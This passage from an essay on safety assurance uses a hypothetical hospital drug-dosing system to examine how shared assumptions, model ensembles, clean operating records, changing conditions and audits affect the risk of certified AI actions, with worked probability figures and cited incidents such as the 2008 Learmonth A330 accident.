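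The second model also reduces only the risk from the world model. In the earlier chain, the chance of a fault was put at 0.7% for the world model, 0.2% for the specification and 0.1% for the proof checker. If the second model reduces the world model's figure to 0.1%, the upper limit on the total falls from 1% to 0.4%. The cap of 10 milligrams per litre, the proof checker and the tank equation used in both models are still shared.

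A set of models helps most when the models differ on the fact that turns out to matter. In the puzzle experiment, one of the wrong figures came from a missing rule about when the player's block collects fuel. A proof covering both versions of that rule would have established only the lower figure, 19, which was correct. But the system would have needed to consider the second version before it could cover both. If the same pharmacologists write all the models, the models will probably omit the same interactions, just as the students in 1984 made mistakes with the same geometry.

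The chain could instead give each model a weight and have the system prove a limit on the probability of an overdose. This blocks fewer doses, but the weights become another shared assumption.

### What a clean record can show

A chain that doesn't trust its clearance rule can start with a small number of doses and expand if nothing goes wrong. Each safe dose is slight evidence for the rule. By Bayes' rule, after n doses without an overdose the chance that the rule is false is

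δ(1 − q)^n / [δ(1 − q)^n + 1 − δ]

With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.001, the chance falls quickly:

| Doses without an overdose | Updated chance that the rule is false | Chance that a false rule would have caused an overdose by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.91% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.05% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005% | over 99.99% |

Starting small lets the chain stop after the first overdose. If it learns the result of each dose before giving the next, a false rule causes one overdose instead of 100. The chance of at least one overdose over the whole run is still about 1%, because the chain finds out that the rule is false only when an overdose happens.

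In practice the chain would review its results in stages, and the size of those stages affects how many overdoses a false rule causes. If the first stage is 1,000 doses, there is a 37% chance that a false rule causes no overdose in it. If none occurs, the other 99,000 doses go ahead, so a false rule causes about 37 overdoses on average. A first stage of 10,000 doses almost always shows that the rule is false, but causes an average of ten overdoses. Stages of 1,000, then 9,000, then 90,000 reduce the average to about four.

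These figures depend heavily on q. If a false rule would harm only one patient in 100,000, then 10,000 doses without harm lower the probability that the rule is false from 1% to just 0.91%. A clean record rules out frequent harm much faster than rare harm, and Butler and Finelli conclude that testing can't feasibly establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. The record is also weaker evidence if q later rises, for example because a new AI system searches more widely for treatments.

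#### When conditions change

Experience gives no protection against an assumption that is true now and becomes false later. Let F be the event that doctors will begin to prescribe the second drug next year, and suppose that F has a probability of 1%. Until they do, every certified dose is safe whether or not F is going to happen. So

P(clean record | F) = P(clean record | not F) = 1

and Bayes' rule leaves the probability of F exactly where it was. After a million clean doses it is still 1%. The table above applies only to a rule that was already false when the record began.

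Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, people can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around these cars as they get used to them, and the earlier test results would then no longer support that conclusion.

The chain could restart its count whenever conditions change, but someone has to notice the change and see that it matters. A list of premises would help if it linked the clearance rule to the drugs patients take, so that a new prescription prompted a review. Blood tests could reveal the problem even if nobody had thought of the drug interaction.

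### Audit and repair

All these methods treat concentration as a problem, but it also means that auditors know where to look. Ammann's response is to build better tools for those auditors. Several people can examine and correct a written assumption. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also expect narrow AI systems to help by finding surprising consequences of a draft specification before anyone uses it.

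Suppose the chain has 300 hours for reviewing clearance rules, and every 100 hours spent on a rule halves the chance that it is false. Spending all 300 hours on one shared rule lowers that chance from 1% to 0.125%, and the expected number of overdoses from 1 to 0.125. If 100 separate rules each cover 1,000 doses, each rule gets three hours, and the expected number of overdoses falls only to 0.98. The first hour of review lowers the chance of error about as much for the shared rule as for a separate one, but the shared rule covers 100 times as many doses.

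This advantage shrinks if the reviewers don't know enough to find the mistake. If nobody on the team had heard of the second drug, another 300 hours would achieve little, and the chance would stop halving.

Correcting a shared assumption has as wide an effect as the original error. Once the pharmacologists change 4 litres to 2, the AI system can search for new proofs for every patient. It will find them for everyone on 20 milligrams an hour or less, and doctors can concentrate on the rest. If 1,000 doctors had each used a personal rule of thumb, someone would have had to find and correct every rule. A correction still has to reach the people who need it. For example, the false proof of the Collatz conjecture got past only those copies of the second kernel that nobody had updated.

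The case for concentration is weaker when people discover a fault only because it does harm. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth in Australia because its software used a poor method for filtering out false spikes in sensor readings. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no separately designed backup. Its makers have since revised it, which corrected the fault for other aircraft, but too late for the people on that flight. If an AI system's first unsafe action disables the people who would repair the fault, they can't make the repair, however many certificates it would have corrected.

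Some faults also take a long time to repair. Software updates could only partly protect the processors that Spectre affected, and many will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them. Suppose the hospital gives 100,000 doses a year and discovers that its rule is false. If it keeps the pumps running, it can expect an overdose about every four days. Running them during a one-day repair is a moderate risk, but running them for the three years it might take to replace equipment would mean about 300 overdoses.

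The chain would presumably switch the pumps off instead. Because the rule is shared, Patient A and everyone else on a certified rate would lose the system at the same time, although most of them were never in danger. With 100 separate rules, one false rule would stop only one pump in 100.
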